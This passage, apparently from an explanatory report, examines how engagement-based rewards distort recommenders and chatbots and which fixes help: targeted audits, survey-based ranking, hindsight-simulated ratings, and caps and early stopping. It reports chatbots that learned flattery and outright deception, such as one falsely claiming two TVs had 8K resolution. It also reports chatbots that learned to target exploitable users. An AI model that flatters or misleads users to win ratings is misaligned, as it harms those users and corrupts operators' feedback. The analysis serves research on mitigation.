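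To do this, the operator has to identify vulnerable users before reading their conversations. It could use what users have told the assistant about themselves, the assistant's saved notes about them, or a classifier that detects signs of distress. All of these involve sensitive information, so the operator needs a lawful basis for using it and strict limits on who can see it. A list of vulnerable users would also be dangerous if a team responsible for increasing engagement could use it.

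The selection can also miss people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to identify exploitable users by their preference for red over blue, a trait an auditor would not think to check. The operator therefore still needs some random reviews. The operator can also select users by exposure instead of personal traits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

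Reviewers can also concentrate on the turns in a conversation where the reply matters most. Li and colleagues had an AI judge pick out such turns in logged conversations, such as those where the user's request was ambiguous or an earlier answer had gone wrong. They used these turns to predict which versions of an assistant would win A/B tests. With 100 selected cases, their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false predictions, was 66%, compared with 32% for 100 random cases. With 1,000 cases, the advantage shrank to about three points. The result suggests that targeted sampling could help a small audit, but because the target was engagement, it does not show how well the method would find harm.

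An audit of real conversations can reveal new kinds of behaviour that a fixed set of test prompts may miss. But reviewers may overlook behaviour that their standard does not mention. If a company repeatedly chooses the version with the best audit result, it will also gradually select for faults that its reviewers fail to see. A second team that reviews only the final choice would help reveal these faults.

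### Asking users a better question

An operator that knows its reward is wrong can change what the reward measures. For recommenders, the most developed approach is to survey a random sample of users about individual items and train a model to predict their answers. Random sampling reaches people who never press a feedback button, although they can still decline to answer.

Most such surveys ask about the item just seen. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, instead asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return to it for "more posts like this". They asked this after randomly chosen videos, including some that people had skipped, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

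The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. A model based on past behaviour, demographics and the video was right 78% of the time, and adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Answers about whether the video was worth the person's time, or whether it matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

The video did not necessarily cause the return. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" no matter what they just watched. The model adjusts for past use, but probably not for everything that makes a person attached to a platform.

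The better test is whether using the answers improves the feed. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a small model to predict p, the probability of a positive answer, for every user and video. They then adjusted the normal ranking score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
- If p is below 0.38, it loses an amount proportional to 0.38 − p.
- Otherwise its score stays the same.

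In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%. The clearest gain was therefore that users saw less content they objected to. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test cannot establish long-term value.

The question is also weak because it asks people what they will do, which can differ from what they would like to do. The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, who wishes the potato chips would go away, might truthfully say that he is very likely to eat more of them. Creators could exploit the question by ending every video on a cliffhanger. Because the prediction relies partly on engagement data, it can go out of date as the feed changes, so the operator has to keep surveying.

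### Other surveys and their long-term effects

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking that uses viewers' answers to a survey question about how well a video matches their interests. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but does not say how long the test ran. However, 37% of the videos the model identified as good matches were not.

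*Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, by Kapil, Giemza and colleagues, describes how Pinterest asked users to rate how visually pleasing its images were. Pinterest collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 Pins and trained a small model to predict which of two images people would rate higher. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of misclicks and unusual tastes. In A/B tests, the model reduced the number of sessions with low-quality content and increased saves. But Pinterest surveyed only images of medium to high quality, so the model's scores for worse images are extrapolations. The scores also don't measure the quality of the linked page, which can be misleading even when the image is attractive.

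Neither company has published long-term results for these models. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this link. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys.

One difficulty is that a model has to predict nearly all the answers. A platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. A ranking based on these predictions can improve the average feed and still be wrong about most individual videos.

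Wording also matters, because people give different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until an innocuous question justifies a demotion it already wanted to make. Publishing the rejected wordings would make this easier to spot.

### Asking after the consequences

People still answer surveys about a video or reply before most of its effects occur. An assistant's operator could instead ask a week later whether the advice worked. This can help a lot even if the operator asks few people. In the earlier example, flattery had a learned advantage of 0.06 − 0.5c, where c is the share of harms that reach the data. Suppose the operator follows up on a random 5% of conversations, everyone replies, and half of those harmed recognise the harm. If the operator counts each answer 20 times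 to represent the people not asked, c is 0.5 on average and the advantage becomes −0.19.

In practice many people would not reply, and those whose friendship or job had suffered might be the least willing. Weighting each answer by 20 also makes the estimate noisier, and the operator would have to wait a week for each answer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead of waiting for them. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' details. In ordinary training, a language model playing the shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. With hindsight simulation, the shopper first chose a product or bought nothing, then learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and only then rated the chatbot.

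The researchers could compute the true value of each choice. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product earned 1. Under ordinary training, ratings rose while the true value fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under training with hindsight, both ratings and true value rose.

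The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

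Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so an operator with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The method works because a persuasive description can change what a shopper expects but not the product that arrives. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore earns no extra reward by distorting the shopper's expectations, even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot said. But the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from a mistaken simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that confronting a relative usually ends well, advice to confront relatives will earn a high reward.

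Shopping is also an easy case, since facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution are clear-cut. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold over several stages would need a more elaborate simulation. A simulator of personal advice would have to predict how a friend reacts and how the user feels months later, and its predictions would go out of date as people and circumstances changed. Hindsight ratings would also miss induced preference shift, as in Alice's case.

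### Training less hard on the signal

An operator that cannot repair a signal can limit its influence. For example, after their failed release, Nie and colleagues used predicted reactions only to choose which of several replies a chatbot imitates.

This form of training can have a strong effect. Suppose that 30% of the chatbot's replies are flattering, it writes four replies to each prompt, and flattering replies always get higher predicted scores than the others. The highest-scoring reply is then flattering 76% of the time. If the chatbot learns to match these choices and the operator repeats the process, the share exceeds 99% after the second round. If the operator instead discarded only the lowest-scoring reply and chose at random among the other three, the share would rise from 30% to about 40% in the first round.

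Filtering training examples with a separate judge can also fail. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned harmful behaviour from the mild examples that passed the filter.

User signals can also help decide which versions to release. Li and colleagues use their engagement score only to choose which versions of an assistant get a seven-day A/B test, and leave the launch decision to the test and human review. They warn that "engagement is not user welfare", and that the score could screen out a version that helps a small group without changing the overall average. They recommend that people review low-scoring versions before rejecting them.

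A company that always releases the version with the highest engagement still selects for engagement. A safer rule is to consider any version that users like at least about as much as the current one, then choose among these by accuracy or audit results. Under OpenAI's newer launch rules, problems with honesty or personality can also block a release.

Caps limit how much one signal can contribute. In Bakhshi and colleagues' ranking, a video with a predicted probability of 0.99 gets the same boost as one with 0.77, so raising the prediction further has no benefit. Some platforms cap the effect of user reports and blocks, because groups of users coordinate to bury posts they dislike. Meta similarly caps its reward model's win rate.

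A cap works well against rare, extreme scores, such as a score of 10,000 points that a faulty reward model gives a string, but it does little about a small advantage across thousands of ordinary replies. The half-point advantage of flattery in the earlier example would fall below almost any cap, so correcting it requires a penalty specifically for flattery, such as the one Shapira and colleagues propose.

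Stopping training early helps if the policy improves before it gets worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. To decide when to stop, the operator needs a measure other than the reward, but comparing many stopping points on the same audit would gradually make that audit less reliable too. In Liang and colleagues' shopping simulation, true value declined steadily during training on immediate ratings, so stopping sooner would have reduced the damage but not made the advice better than it was before training.

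### Can a company afford to correct the reward?

An obvious objection is that these services depend on engagement and retention for revenue. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% higher long-term daily use than users with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10% more time. A company that gave up this extra use could lose users to a competitor that did not, and its more careful system would then protect fewer people.

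Cunningham replies that companies value engagement mainly because it helps retain users, and would give up a good deal of it for better retention. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time, which reduced clicks at first but later increased retention. Facebook found that demoting clickbait and similar posts also kept users for longer in most cases. These companies accepted a short-term loss because they had evidence of a later gain, which gives companies a commercial reason to run long tests.

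Sometimes a company has to act before it has that evidence. *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock* (Marioni, 2025) describes how Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, restricted social features to protect children. The share price fell, but Marioni credits the decision with helping to make the site popular with young people. This is a single case, so it doesn't show that such decisions usually succeed.

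The reply applies only to harms that eventually drive people away. Cunningham points out that abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship often increase both engagement and retention, so a platform that removes them can lose users even in the long run. Flattery from chatbots may have the same effect, since people in experiments trusted flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again.

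Platforms pay to reduce such content. Cunningham estimates that they often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, regulators and journalists object to what they see. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders rarely see the harm unless a user publishes the chat or the company shares its audits.
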